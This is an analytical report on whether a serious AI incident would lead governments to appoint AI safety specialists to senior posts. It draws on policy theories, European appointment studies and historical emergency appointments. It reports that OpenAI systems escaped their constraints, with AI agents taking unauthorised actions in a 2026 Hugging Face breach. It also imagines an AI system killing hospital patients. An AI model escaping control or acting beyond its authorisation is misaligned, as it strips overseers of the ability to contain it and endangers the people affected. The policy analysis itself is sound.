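# Would an AI Warning Shot Bring AI Safety Specialists into Senior Government Posts?

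## What would count as a warning shot, a specialist and a senior role

In AI policy, a warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to change what officials think they must do, but not so severe that they can no longer respond. The term is common in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Many people in the field expect governments to take the worst risks seriously only after such an incident. Even then, a government in a hurry may prefer people it already knows, such as intelligence officials, executives and lawyers, to the specialists who predicted the incident. In that case, the specialists might get a seat on an advisory panel or no role at all.

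The question became practical in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), AI systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints in a series of incidents that began with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 October President Donald Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Because this is only one appointment to one kind of post, a more general answer first requires defining which incidents, people and posts count.

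### The incident

Some writers reserve "warning shot" for an event that harms nobody, as in the literal sense. Others use it for a disaster with real victims that signals something worse to come. *The AI Safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a broader definition that includes alarming results from safety tests, the release of a strong AI agent, mass automation of office jobs, accidents and misuse. *When have warning shots led to international* even counts a product launch, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as an early warning shot. Several governments set up AI safety institutes afterwards.

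This range is too wide to test anything with. A government facing an embarrassment can wait for a normal hiring round, while one facing mass casualties probably can't. So it makes sense to separate incidents by size:

1. **An embarrassing failure.** In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The damage was to Microsoft's reputation.
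2. **A costly breach without deaths.** The Hugging Face breach belongs here. Organisations lose money, data or control of their systems, and officials have to respond, but nobody dies.
3. **A disaster with many victims.** *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) puts the threshold at billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with "catastrophic risk" in California's Senate Bill 53. The California law also covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

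No known AI incident has reached the third size. Evidence about how governments find people after an incident of that size therefore has to come from wars, other national emergencies and industrial accidents, and those cases may not apply well to AI.

Whether an incident counts as a warning shot depends on how people interpret it, not just on its size. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted by a commenter beneath *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argued after the Sydney episode that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person saw a warning in Sydney's behaviour, while another saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* requires that the event fall well outside what people had thought plausible and that they blame AI for it, whether or not AI was at fault. It also requires that the event turn them against further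 AI development and that a legitimate policy response be available. Requiring a backlash makes sense if the aim is to restrain AI development, but it is too strict for a question about appointments, because an incident that persuaded officials to spend more on AI for defence would also create posts to fill.

The part about blame probably matters most for appointments, because officials look for people who fit their diagnosis. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, which points to intelligence and cybersecurity officials. A company also failed to control its own product, which points to lawyers and regulators. And AI agents did things that nobody had authorised, which is the problem AI safety researchers study. All three descriptions are accurate, and the facts don't require an official to prefer the last. Clayton had already called super intelligence a "national security issue" in a September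 interview with CNBC, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and on that view an intelligence chief is an obvious person to put in charge.

Loss of control is the most relevant kind of incident, but it has no shared definition yet, and having one would leave less room for argument. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes it as models departing from their authorised limits until a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. It also warns that this would likely happen gradually, without obvious warning signals. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on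 criteria for detection. Until they do, whoever first describes an incident persuasively will have a good deal of influence over whom governments call on.

It is also possible that nobody gets a senior post, because a government that barely reacts to a warning shot would create few new ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction risk, expresses doubt that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning would bring a fitting response. It draws a comparison with COVID-19, which most people agree governments handled badly.

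### The candidates

In this report, an AI safety specialist is someone whose main work before the incident was research, evaluation or policy on severe risks from advanced AI. The work must predate the incident because many people claim a long-standing interest in a subject once it is in the news.

AI safety specialists include technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they don't, and evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often at independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR. Safety policy staff, many of them at think tanks, work on laws, standards and emergency plans. Safety staff at AI companies may do any of these jobs, but the government may be regulating their employer, buying from it or in a dispute with it. Having worked for such a company can outweigh everything else on a specialist's CV. Collin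 Burns, an AI safety researcher, briefly ran the US government's AI testing centre in April 2026. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had him removed when it realised that he had once worked for the AI company Anthropic.

The rivals are insiders, people the appointers already know through earlier office, national security work, corporate leadership, law or politics. For convenience, we sort them into three groups. The national security group comes from the military, intelligence and related agencies. The industry group consists of executives and investors. The law group consists of practising lawyers, prosecutors and people who have run regulators.

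Real careers fit these categories badly. Clayton, for example, is a lawyer by training and a national security official by office, and has also chaired a large company. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he co-headed the corporate practice and helped set up a cybersecurity practice. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020, and then the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. He later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his cases included terrorism and espionage, and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. The other members of the force are no easier to classify. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that all four studied law, including Scott Kupor, who spent years at the venture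 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, once Uber's chief business officer.

A count of "lawyers" against "industry people" would therefore reflect the counting rule more than the government. The relevant comparison is whether they had worked mainly on severe risks from AI, and the biographies show that none of the four had.

A person can also be both a specialist and an insider, since the first term describes their work and the second describes who knows them. If a safety researcher who served in an earlier administration gets a post, it will be hard to tell whether they were chosen for their expertise or their connections.

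### The posts

A deciding post is one whose holder can direct agencies or settle policy. Cabinet members, regulators' chairs and heads of White House task forces hold such posts. Clayton holds two. The president nominated him as intelligence chief, and the Senate confirmed him in July. His appointment as head of the task force took only an announcement by the president on social media. It is still unclear how much power the task force post carries. Financial Express reports that the task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, and its stated job is to coordinate. Much of Clayton's ability to give orders comes from the intelligence post, which he already held.

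A technical post is a job running testing, research or analysis inside government. Two bodies matter most for such posts.

CAISI is a centre in the US Commerce Department whose scientists and engineers test advanced AI models, some of them unreleased. They test for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI.

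The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Director of CAISI is the standard example of a technical post. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns in April after a long career in government science, held it for three months.

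An advisory post is a seat on a commission, council or panel that can make recommendations but not give orders. David Sacks, a technology investor, has one as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for a report on AI risks. Sacks was previously the White House "AI and crypto czar", and the press now calls Clayton the AI czar. "Czar" is an informal title, so each holder's powers have to be checked. KUNR says Sacks's earlier job was to advise the administration on AI policy, whereas Clayton leads a task force of senior officials.

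Surge staff are outside experts who come in for weeks or months to help with an emergency. A clear example is the small team of engineers that repaired HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, after its failed launch in October 2013. One of them, Mikey Dickerson of Google, became head of the new US Digital Service the following year. Nothing quite like that has happened with AI. The nearest equivalent is a White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the director of the federal personnel office 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a programme called the US Tech Force. Its recruits normally stay for about two years, which is longer than surge staff do. Surge staff are rarely senior, but they are worth tracking because they can move into senior posts, as Dickerson did.

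The power to appoint differs by post and by country:

| Kind of post | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The president, with Senate consent for cabinet members and the heads of major regulators; the president alone for White House roles | The prime minister or another minister, with no binding vote in Parliament |
| Technical | Usually the head of the agency | The civil service, normally through open competition |
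| Advisory | The president or an agency head | Usually a minister |
| Surge staff | The agency that needs them | The department that needs them, on short-term terms |

British ministers by convention sit in Parliament, so a prime minister who wants an outsider in a post with decision-making power usually has to give that person a seat in the House of Lords. An American president can put an outsider in charge of a White House task force immediately. The British system gives technical staff more protection, at least formally, because civil servants keep their jobs when ministers change.

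The American column also leaves out much of what happens in practice. Formally, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. When Fall left in July, Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, and he had reportedly spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Yet Burns seems to have lost the post because the White House objected. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there, and by November ABC News cited two former officials as saying that the centre had begun reporting informally to the White House. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish such a centre in law under the commerce secretary, which might give the formal reporting line more weight.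 For now, a candidate to lead CAISI needs the agency's approval and no objection from the White House.

### The test

Each case in the following sections gets the same four questions:

1. Who got which kind of post?
2. How soon after the event?
3. For how long?
4. What did they already have, by way of office, clearance, reputation or relationships?

Clayton got a deciding post less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, and it is too early to measure how long he will keep it. Trump gave another job to a sitting official rather than recruiting someone new. Clayton already had a top post in the intelligence community, recent Senate approval and a working relationship with Trump that went back to 2017.

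Burns and Fall took office before the July breach, so their appointments provide a baseline for judging its effects. In a fairly calm month, someone in government was willing to pick a safety specialist for a technical post, and the administration replaced him with an insider within days. If another specialist became director of CAISI now, that alone would not show that the breach had made such appointments more likely. Specialists would have to be getting more of these posts than before, or keeping them longer.

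The strongest evidence that a warning shot brings specialists into power would be if specialists who had never held office took decision-making posts within months and still held them a year later. Timing matters because the policy window, the short period when a problem has attention and a major change can pass, may close quickly, and an appointment two years later could have many other causes. If specialists gained ground in technical posts while insiders kept the decision-making ones, the answer would be a qualified yes, because specialists would shape what the government knows about AI systems but others would choose what to do about it. If specialists got only advisory seats and temporary work, or took technical posts and lost them within weeks, the answer would be closer to no. Meetings, testimony and invitations to comment don't count as appointments.

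Incidents that led to no appointments have to stay in the sample. Otherwise "warning shot" would mean "an incident after which the government hired people", and the conclusion would follow from the definition. A harder problem is that the public record shows who got a job but seldom who turned one down. When no specialist is appointed after an incident, officials may never have asked one, or the person they asked may have declined or not got through vetting.

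## What theories of crisis policymaking predict, and what statistical studies find

Political scientists have studied how crises change policy in far more detail than how they change who holds office. Their theories rarely mention appointments, but most have implications for them. Some statistical studies do cover appointments, mostly those of European finance ministers and prime ministers. People who worry about AI risk have also been arguing about how to prepare for a warning shot, often using the same theories.

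### Four theories and what they imply about people

The most widely used account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials decide that a condition needs action, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists write and criticise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, interest-group pressure and changes of administration. Major change becomes possible when the three are joined during a policy window by what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a proposal and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

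Kingdon also separated visible participants, such as the president, senior appointees and leading members of Congress, from hidden ones, such as academics, career officials and congressional staff. The visible participants largely determine which problems get attention, and the hidden ones have more influence over the solutions considered. AI safety specialists start out in the hidden group. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that they have a decent chance of writing the plan, but it gives little reason to expect them to run it. Successful policy entrepreneurs also tend to have political connections as well as expertise and persistence, and a persistent specialist can easily lack the connections.

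A warning shot resembles what the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event. (The phrase is originally John Kingdon's, according to a comment on the forum post *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*.) Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and harmful or potentially harmful. It affects a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, which leaves officials little time to settle on their own version of events. A gradual loss of control over AI systems, which the Institute for Security and Technology considers likely, would not be sudden enough to qualify.

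Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events changed the agenda more where an organised community was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, but hurricanes had no comparable group. Birkland also found that groups who benefit from existing policy try to contain the issue. A warning shot should therefore help AI safety specialists if they are already organised, but it should also mobilise AI companies. Much of Birkland's evidence comes from testimony in Congress, and being invited to testify is very different from being offered a government job.

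Peter Haas's theory is the most encouraging for specialists. In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. His mechanism works in steps:

1. A shock or a technically complex problem leaves leaders unsure what is happening, and perhaps unsure what their own interests are.
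2. They look for people who can explain it.
3. The explanation shapes which policies they want.
4. Members of the community take positions in government, and their influence lasts after the shock has passed.

Haas's theory is the only one of the four in which a crisis leads fairly directly to experts holding office, but the experts have to agree with each other and officials have to recognise them as the relevant experts. AI safety specialists share a concern about severe risks but disagree about how likely those risks are and what would reduce them, and many other AI researchers think the concern is exaggerated. Cybersecurity professionals also have recognised expertise, and much older links to government, so an uncertain president could turn to experts, as Haas predicts, but choose them instead of AI safety specialists.

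In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), David E. Lewis explains that presidents want to control agencies and also need to reward supporters. Loyal appointees help with both, but they may know less about an agency's work than its career staff do. Presidents therefore have to trade loyalty against competence, and the balance depends on the post, because a weak appointee does more damage in some agencies than in others.

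A crisis could shift this trade-off either way. It makes incompetence more damaging because failures will be public, and disloyalty more damaging because the appointee will be making decisions on an issue the president now cares about. For a post with decision-making power, loyalty probably matters more, since a president can hire technical advisers separately. For a technical post, competence should count for more, although the president may still care who signs off on a test result that could embarrass him. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI because of his previous employer fits this theory much better than it fits Haas's.

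The theories lead to different expectations for each kind of post:

| Theory | Deciding posts | Technical posts | Advisory posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams | Sitting officials, or specialists with political connections | Specialists whose proposals officials already know | Specialists with proposals ready |
| Birkland's focusing events | Little change unless an organised group forces it | Specialists, if they organised before the event | Specialists and their opponents |
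| Haas's epistemic communities | Specialists, after they have gained influence inside government | Specialists, fairly soon | Specialists, almost at once |
| Lewis's loyalty and competence | Loyal insiders | Competent people who pass a loyalty check | A mixture of experts and supporters |

Haas and Lewis disagree most clearly about posts with decision-making power. An official who doesn't understand AI needs an expert more than usual, but is also worse at telling a good expert from a bad one, which is a reason to choose someone familiar instead. Both responses could occur in one government, with an insider at the top and specialists working underneath. Haas would then expect some of those specialists to rise over time, while on Lewis's account they would stay where they were until they had proved their loyalty.

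### What happened to European finance ministers

The closest statistical test comes from economic crises. Alexiadou and Gunaydin (2018), in *Commitment or Expertise?*, collected the backgrounds of finance ministers in 13 West European democracies from 1980 to 2014 to find out whether prime ministers appoint unelected experts in a crisis for what they know or for what they are willing to do.

Alexiadou and Gunaydin define an "expert" as someone who has worked in economics, finance or academia, whether or not they also have a political career. A "technocrat" is an expert who has never held elected office, before or after the appointment. A "high-ranking" minister has been a party leader, deputy leader or leader of the parliamentary group, and an "experienced" one has already spent more than four years in cabinet. They used logistic regression on 444 observations, one per country per year, to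 estimate how crises changed the odds of each kind of appointment. Their controls included the type of government and whether the prime minister's party held the finance ministry.

The main results for the 2008 financial crisis were:

| Kind of finance minister | Odds relative to before 2008 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Technocrat | 7.9 times | Yes |
| High-ranking politician | 6.3 times | Yes |
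| High-ranking politician with expertise | 3.2 times | Yes |
| Experienced minister | 2.1 times | No |
| Expert of any kind | 1.6 times | No |

These are odds, so they overstate the change in how often each kind of minister appeared. In the raw data, technocrats rose from 10 to 26 percent of finance ministers, roughly tripling their odds before any controls. The inflation and currency crises of earlier decades had smaller effects, multiplying the odds by about 2.3 for technocrats and 2.7 for high-ranking politicians.

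In a crisis, prime ministers turned to outsiders and to the most senior people in their own parties to about the same extent. This is evidence against the expectation that a crisis will replace politicians with experts.

Alexiadou and Gunaydin attribute the appointment of technocrats to the career risks that politicians face. After 2008, finance ministers had to cut spending and raise taxes, which could end a politician's career. A technocrat does not depend on voters, probably believes in the policy, and cares about the opinion of other economists. If this explanation is right, prime ministers should appoint technocrats most often where politicians are most exposed to voters, which is in systems where people vote for individual candidates and members of the same party compete for votes. Where party leaders control the candidate list, they can protect a minister who does something unpopular.

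The data fit this prediction. Alexiadou and Gunaydin scored electoral systems from 0, the most party-centred, to 20, with an average of about 5. At a score of 0, the 2008 crisis multiplied the odds of an experienced minister by 7.2 and those of a technocrat by 3.0. At a score of 5, their coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of an experienced minister by about 1.9 and those of a technocrat by about 9.2. At 10, an experienced minister becomes less likely than before the crisis. If governments had simply needed someone who understood economics, their choices would not have varied so much with the electoral system.

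I would put less weight on the exact numbers because the confidence intervals are wide. The reported standard error implies that the 7.9 for technocrats could be anything from about 1.5 to 41. The figure for experts in general could be anything from about 0.5 to 5, so the study didn't find an increase but can't rule out a large one. The crisis variable is also crude. It separates the years before 2008 from those after, so it would pick up anything else that changed in Europe at that time.

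Another result favours experts who are insiders. In party-centred systems, the odds of a finance minister with both economic expertise and long cabinet experience rose 4.7 times after 2008. Prime ministers seem to have liked this combination when they could get it. The AI equivalent would be a safety specialist who had served in an earlier administration, and there are few of those.

### When parties hand over the top job

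In *Dodging the bullet*, Wratil and Pastorella (2018) studied prime ministers, who hold the most powerful decision-making post, across 469 government formations in 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013. They found that political scandals and recessions were major drivers of governments led by nonpartisan technocrats. The president's powers and the number and polarisation of the parties had no independent effect.

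Their explanation is that parties normally want to govern, and give up the chance only when governing has become a liability. A technocratic prime minister takes the blame for unpopular decisions and may restore some credibility. In her doctoral thesis, *Technocratic Governments*, Pastorella singled out scandals among the crises that make such appointments more likely.

Even so, technocratic cabinets are rare. *When are technocratic cabinets formed?*, a separate study of the same question, counts 25 in Wratil and Pastorella's data, about 5 percent of the governments formed. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful could noticeably change the estimates.

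Whether an AI safety specialist gets a senior AI post may depend on whether anyone else wants it. Insiders will be attracted to a post that brings money, staff and access to the president, and there is no reason to expect them to leave it to a researcher. They are less likely to want a post whose holder will probably preside over a disaster. Specialists might therefore have their best chance at a post with decision-making power after an incident so bad that ambitious politicians stay away, or after a scandal has discredited the insiders who were in charge.

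Crises aren't the only cause of technocratic appointments, and may not be the most important one. *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe* (Pilet, Puleo and Vittori, 2024) uses data on more than 7,000 ministers, about 900 of them technocrats, and finds that the populist parties' share of the cabinet had the strongest effect on these appointments. Populist parties may lack experienced people, or may prefer outsiders. Either way, knowing which parties were in power before a crisis probably helps a lot in predicting whom the government will appoint during it.

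### What studies of US agencies add

American research instead examines what presidents give up when they choose loyal people. Lewis's article *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave to several hundred federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees got systematically lower grades than those run by career officials. The appointees had, on average, more education and more management experience outside government. The career officials had worked in their agency before and stayed in the job longer, and those were the two differences associated with better grades.

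AI safety specialists from outside government might know far more about AI than a career official and still run a testing centre worse, because they have never had to hire through the civil service or defend a budget. On this evidence, a specialist who has already worked at CAISI would be a better choice to lead it than an equally good researcher who hasn't. But the study is correlational, and presidents may send appointees to programmes that were already in trouble.

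*Presidents and Patronage* (2014), by Gary Hollibaugh, Gabriel Horton and Lewis, examines 1,307 people whom Barack Obama's administration appointed in its first six months. Those chosen mainly to reward political support were more likely to go to agencies that were low on the president's agenda, that already shared his views, or where appointees could do little to affect performance.

If other presidents behave similarly, a warning shot should reduce patronage at an agency like CAISI, because the agency would suddenly matter. That would leave more room to choose people for their competence. But the president could still care about loyalty, and might refuse to give the agency to a donor yet give it to a close associate. Neither American study examined appointments made in an emergency.

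### How far this applies to AI specialists in Washington

European finance ministers are a poor match for American AI officials, and most of the differences make specialists less likely to get deciding posts.

European prime ministers usually choose their ministers from parliament. In the United States, members of Congress have to give up their seats to join the cabinet, and many senior officials have never run for office. By the European definitions, Jay Clayton is an outsider on AI, which is Alexiadou and Gunaydin's term for someone who is neither elected nor an expert in the portfolio. Presidents can find many such people among lawyers, executives and generals, so they aren't limited to choosing between politicians and technocrats.

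A technocrat's willingness to take unpopular decisions also has a different value in AI policy. In the euro crisis, the economists whom prime ministers appointed broadly supported the austerity that creditors were demanding. An AI safety specialist might be just as willing to delay a model release or impose licensing against the wishes of very rich companies. A president who had already decided on such measures would have the same reason to appoint a specialist as prime ministers had to appoint economists, but one who wanted to reassure the public without slowing the industry would have a reason to choose somebody else. The European evidence therefore suggests that the appointment would depend less on how alarmed a president is than on what the president has decided to do.

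In an event study of 21 European democracies, Alexiadou and her co-authors found that appointing technocrats during crises predicted lower bond yields, meaning that the government could borrow more cheaply. Governments get no such financial benefit from appointing a respected AI researcher. Investors may also help technocrats stay in office. Alexiadou and Gunaydin suggest that dismissing one in a crisis would strongly signal the government's priorities, which might explain why technocratic finance ministers often survive reshuffles. Burns did not have this protection from investors at CAISI.

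Economists also belong to an old and recognisable profession, and officials can judge them by their doctorates and their work at central banks and international institutions. Officials have fewer ways to check the competence of AI safety specialists. According to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, supporters of safe AI policy have also come to look partisan because their movement has repeatedly entered, or stumbled into, political alliances. In Lewis's terms, any administration on the other side would rate them lower on loyalty.

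The European studies cover only ministers, so they are weak evidence about technical or advisory posts. Specialists may have a considerably better chance of getting those posts, because the appointer can use their knowledge without giving them the power to make decisions. I know of no statistical study that compares technical appointments before and after a crisis, the comparison most relevant to CAISI.

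### Should specialists prepare for a crisis?

Some people concerned about AI risk have drawn a practical conclusion from Kingdon. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter essay that appears to be by Gabriel Sherman, an independent AI policy researcher in Salt Lake City, argues that advocates can't wait for a crisis to present their ideas, because Congress legislates fast after a disaster, mostly from existing drafts, and listens to people it already trusts. The essay recommends that advocates write short proposals, build long relationships with congressional staff, and know senior officials well enough to be among the first people they call, including when they set up a commission.

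It offers three examples, and the details matter because they are supposed to show who has influence in a crisis.

**The bank rescue of 2008.** According to the essay, the terms of the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) were based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This seems to merge two documents. In April 2008, Treasury staff wrote a memo known as the "Break the Glass" plan, which proposed buying troubled assets from banks. The Treasury sent Congress its three-page draft in September, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Congress added a great deal to that draft, and the House voted down a first version of the bill. Still, the essay is right that the Treasury had a plan on file. Neel Kashkari, who co-wrote the memo, then ran the programme, but he was already a Treasury official.

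*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* uses the same case but stresses the improvisation. In its account, the authorities let Lehman collapse with no plan for its liabilities, then had to get a far larger rescue through Congress three weeks later. The two accounts are compatible, because the Treasury already had a rough idea but was not prepared.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had got into many US agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The essay credits the commission's work with shaping the 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and reports that roughly 80 percent of its recommendations were implemented over five years. The timing fits, but the law came some 15 months after the breach became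 public, so this window was open for much longer than a few weeks. It's also a rare case where preparation led to a job. The commission had recommended a national cyber director, Congress created the post, and the first holder was one of the commissioners, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency.

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to the essay, the act was built on earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support.

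All three examples show that existing drafts are useful, but they are less encouraging for outsiders. The essay acknowledges that in each case the legislation came from relationships inside government. Kashkari and Inglis got the post after writing or helping to write the plan, but they were already insiders. The examples are also all successes. To know how much preparation helps, we would need to count the ready proposals that nobody picked up when a crisis came, and there must be many.

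Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, similarly conclude from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19 that governing through a crisis works best when institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. Their most relevant recommendation is that governments give AI safety and security institutes formal crisis-response mandates in advance, and fund them to carry those mandates out. A specialist at such an institute could then gain authority in an emergency without a new appointment. That looks like an easier route to influence than waiting for a presidential appointment, although it depends on the institute keeping its specialists until the emergency.

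*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* takes its name from the economist's remark that actions in a crisis depend on "the ideas that are lying around". The post reports that congressional staff are easy to meet and often sympathetic, but see little point in pushing a radical policy before an opening comes. If someone presses them anyway, without showing any understanding of their constraints, they judge that person "not serious" and don't revise that opinion. A commenter made the related point that during the upheaval in federal agencies in early 2025, officials under pressure were probably talking only to people they already trusted. Another commenter questioned the whole model, because the Trump administration makes many radical changes without any crisis. If that is right, a warning shot may matter less under this president than his existing preferences do.

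Several writers want a detailed plan for the day after an incident. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to AI incidents and that countries have no common protocol for reporting them. *You (yes, you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* asks readers to plan as if it were the last weeks before the pandemic, and reports that some people found such planning helpful in responding to the Hugging Face breach. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* recommends publicising the incidents most likely to persuade a sceptic who cares about national security, and prioritises work inside the White House for anyone who can get in.

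Governments without a plan can also overreact. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that some US officials floated very restrictive licensing after Anthropic's Mythos model made the risks of unrestricted releases clear to them. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* suggests that an AI catastrophe on the scale of the 11 September attacks might allow responses that would otherwise seem extreme. Officials who respond in these ways may not consult an AI safety specialist first.

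These plans mostly cover who drafts the public explanation, who briefs officials, and which policy to ask for. They contain much less about who could start work in government at short notice. A small exception is Sherman's proposal for a database where Utah legislators could find vetted independent AI experts while drafting bills. A national list of people willing to take a technical post, with their conflicts of interest already checked, would be at least as useful as another set of policy proposals.

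Campaigners for a pause in AI development object, more basically, that warning shots won't save anyone. They imagine an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients across many hospitals. The first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. Lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on a different one or lost interest. On this view, a warning shot's effect depends on how many people already understand the risk, so campaigners should explain the risk now and stop hoping for a disaster.

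I find this persuasive against vague hopes, but less so against preparation. One reply is that people can do the slow work of persuasion and also prepare for a sudden opening. Expecting an opening is a reason to keep proposals ready, protect one's credibility, and get to know officials before asking them for anything. For someone who wants a government post, credibility and relationships with officials are probably worth more than public campaigning, which may even count against them.

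Another reply is that accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them. Aviation safety has plenty of political support, yet investigators still learn things from a crash that they couldn't have worked out beforehand. If AI incidents are similar, governments will need people who can reconstruct what a system did and why, even when the public isn't alarmed. Those would be technical posts that few intelligence officials or corporate lawyers could fill.

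## Who was called in wars and national emergencies

Governments in earlier emergencies also needed people who understood subjects that most officials didn't, such as radar, rockets, bank rescues and vaccines. This section compares six appointments from those emergencies by what each person already had when the shock came.

### Six appointments

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution in Washington, organised American military research in 1940. James Killian, the president of MIT, became President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, took a White House post after the 11 September attacks. Neel Kashkari ran the bank rescue of 2008. In 2020 Moncef Slaoui, a retired vaccine executive, led the American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired Britain's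 Vaccine Taskforce.

| Person | Shock | Appointment | Days | Kind of post | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | German attack on France, 10 May 1940 | 15 June 1940 | 36 | Technical, with its own budget | One year, then six running the successor body |
| Killian | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 7 November 1957 | 34 | Advisory, full-time | 20 months |
| Ridge | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 20 September 2001 (announced) | 9 | Coordinating at first, deciding from 2003 | 15 months, then two years as cabinet secretary |
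| Kashkari | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 6 October 2008 | 21 | Deciding, under the Treasury secretary | 7 months |
| Slaoui | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 65 | Technical, formally as an adviser | 8 months |
| Bingham | The same | 16 May 2020 | 66 | Technical, with ministers approving purchases | 7 months |

| Person | Earlier government work | Clearance or access | Who vouched for them |
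|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | Chaired the federal committee on aviation research | Worked with the Army and Navy through that committee | Harry Hopkins, President Franklin Roosevelt's close adviser |
| Killian | Directed a secret defence study; chaired the president's intelligence board | Full access to defence programmes in 1954–55 | Eisenhower's aides, who had met him before |
| Ridge | Six terms in Congress; governor since 1995 | Knew the president personally | President George W. Bush |
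| Kashkari | Treasury official since 2006 | Already inside the department | Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary |
| Slaoui | No government office | None known | Senior officials who interviewed him |
| Bingham | No government office | None known | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, who asked her himself |

The median is 35 days, which is too short for an open competition and often too short for a full background investigation. The appointers therefore had to pick someone they could already judge or bypass the usual checks.

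The number of days depends on the start date chosen for each emergency. Sputnik and the 2001 attacks have obvious dates, but the other emergencies built up over months. Bush's 36 days become 288 if counted from the outbreak of war in Europe, and Slaoui's 65 become 105 if counted from the US declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January 2020.

The four people who had worked in government before got their posts within 36 days, and the two who hadn't took almost twice as long. Both slow cases come from the same emergency, so this is only weak evidence that government experience speeds up appointments.

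Three of the six had also worked on the problem in advance. Bush had spent months discussing the poor state of military research with other science administrators, Killian had studied the risk of a Soviet surprise attack, and Kashkari had co-written the Treasury's rescue memo. But they did this work inside government or close to it, and none of them was an outside critic whom the president called because events had proved him right.

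### Was Killian an outsider?

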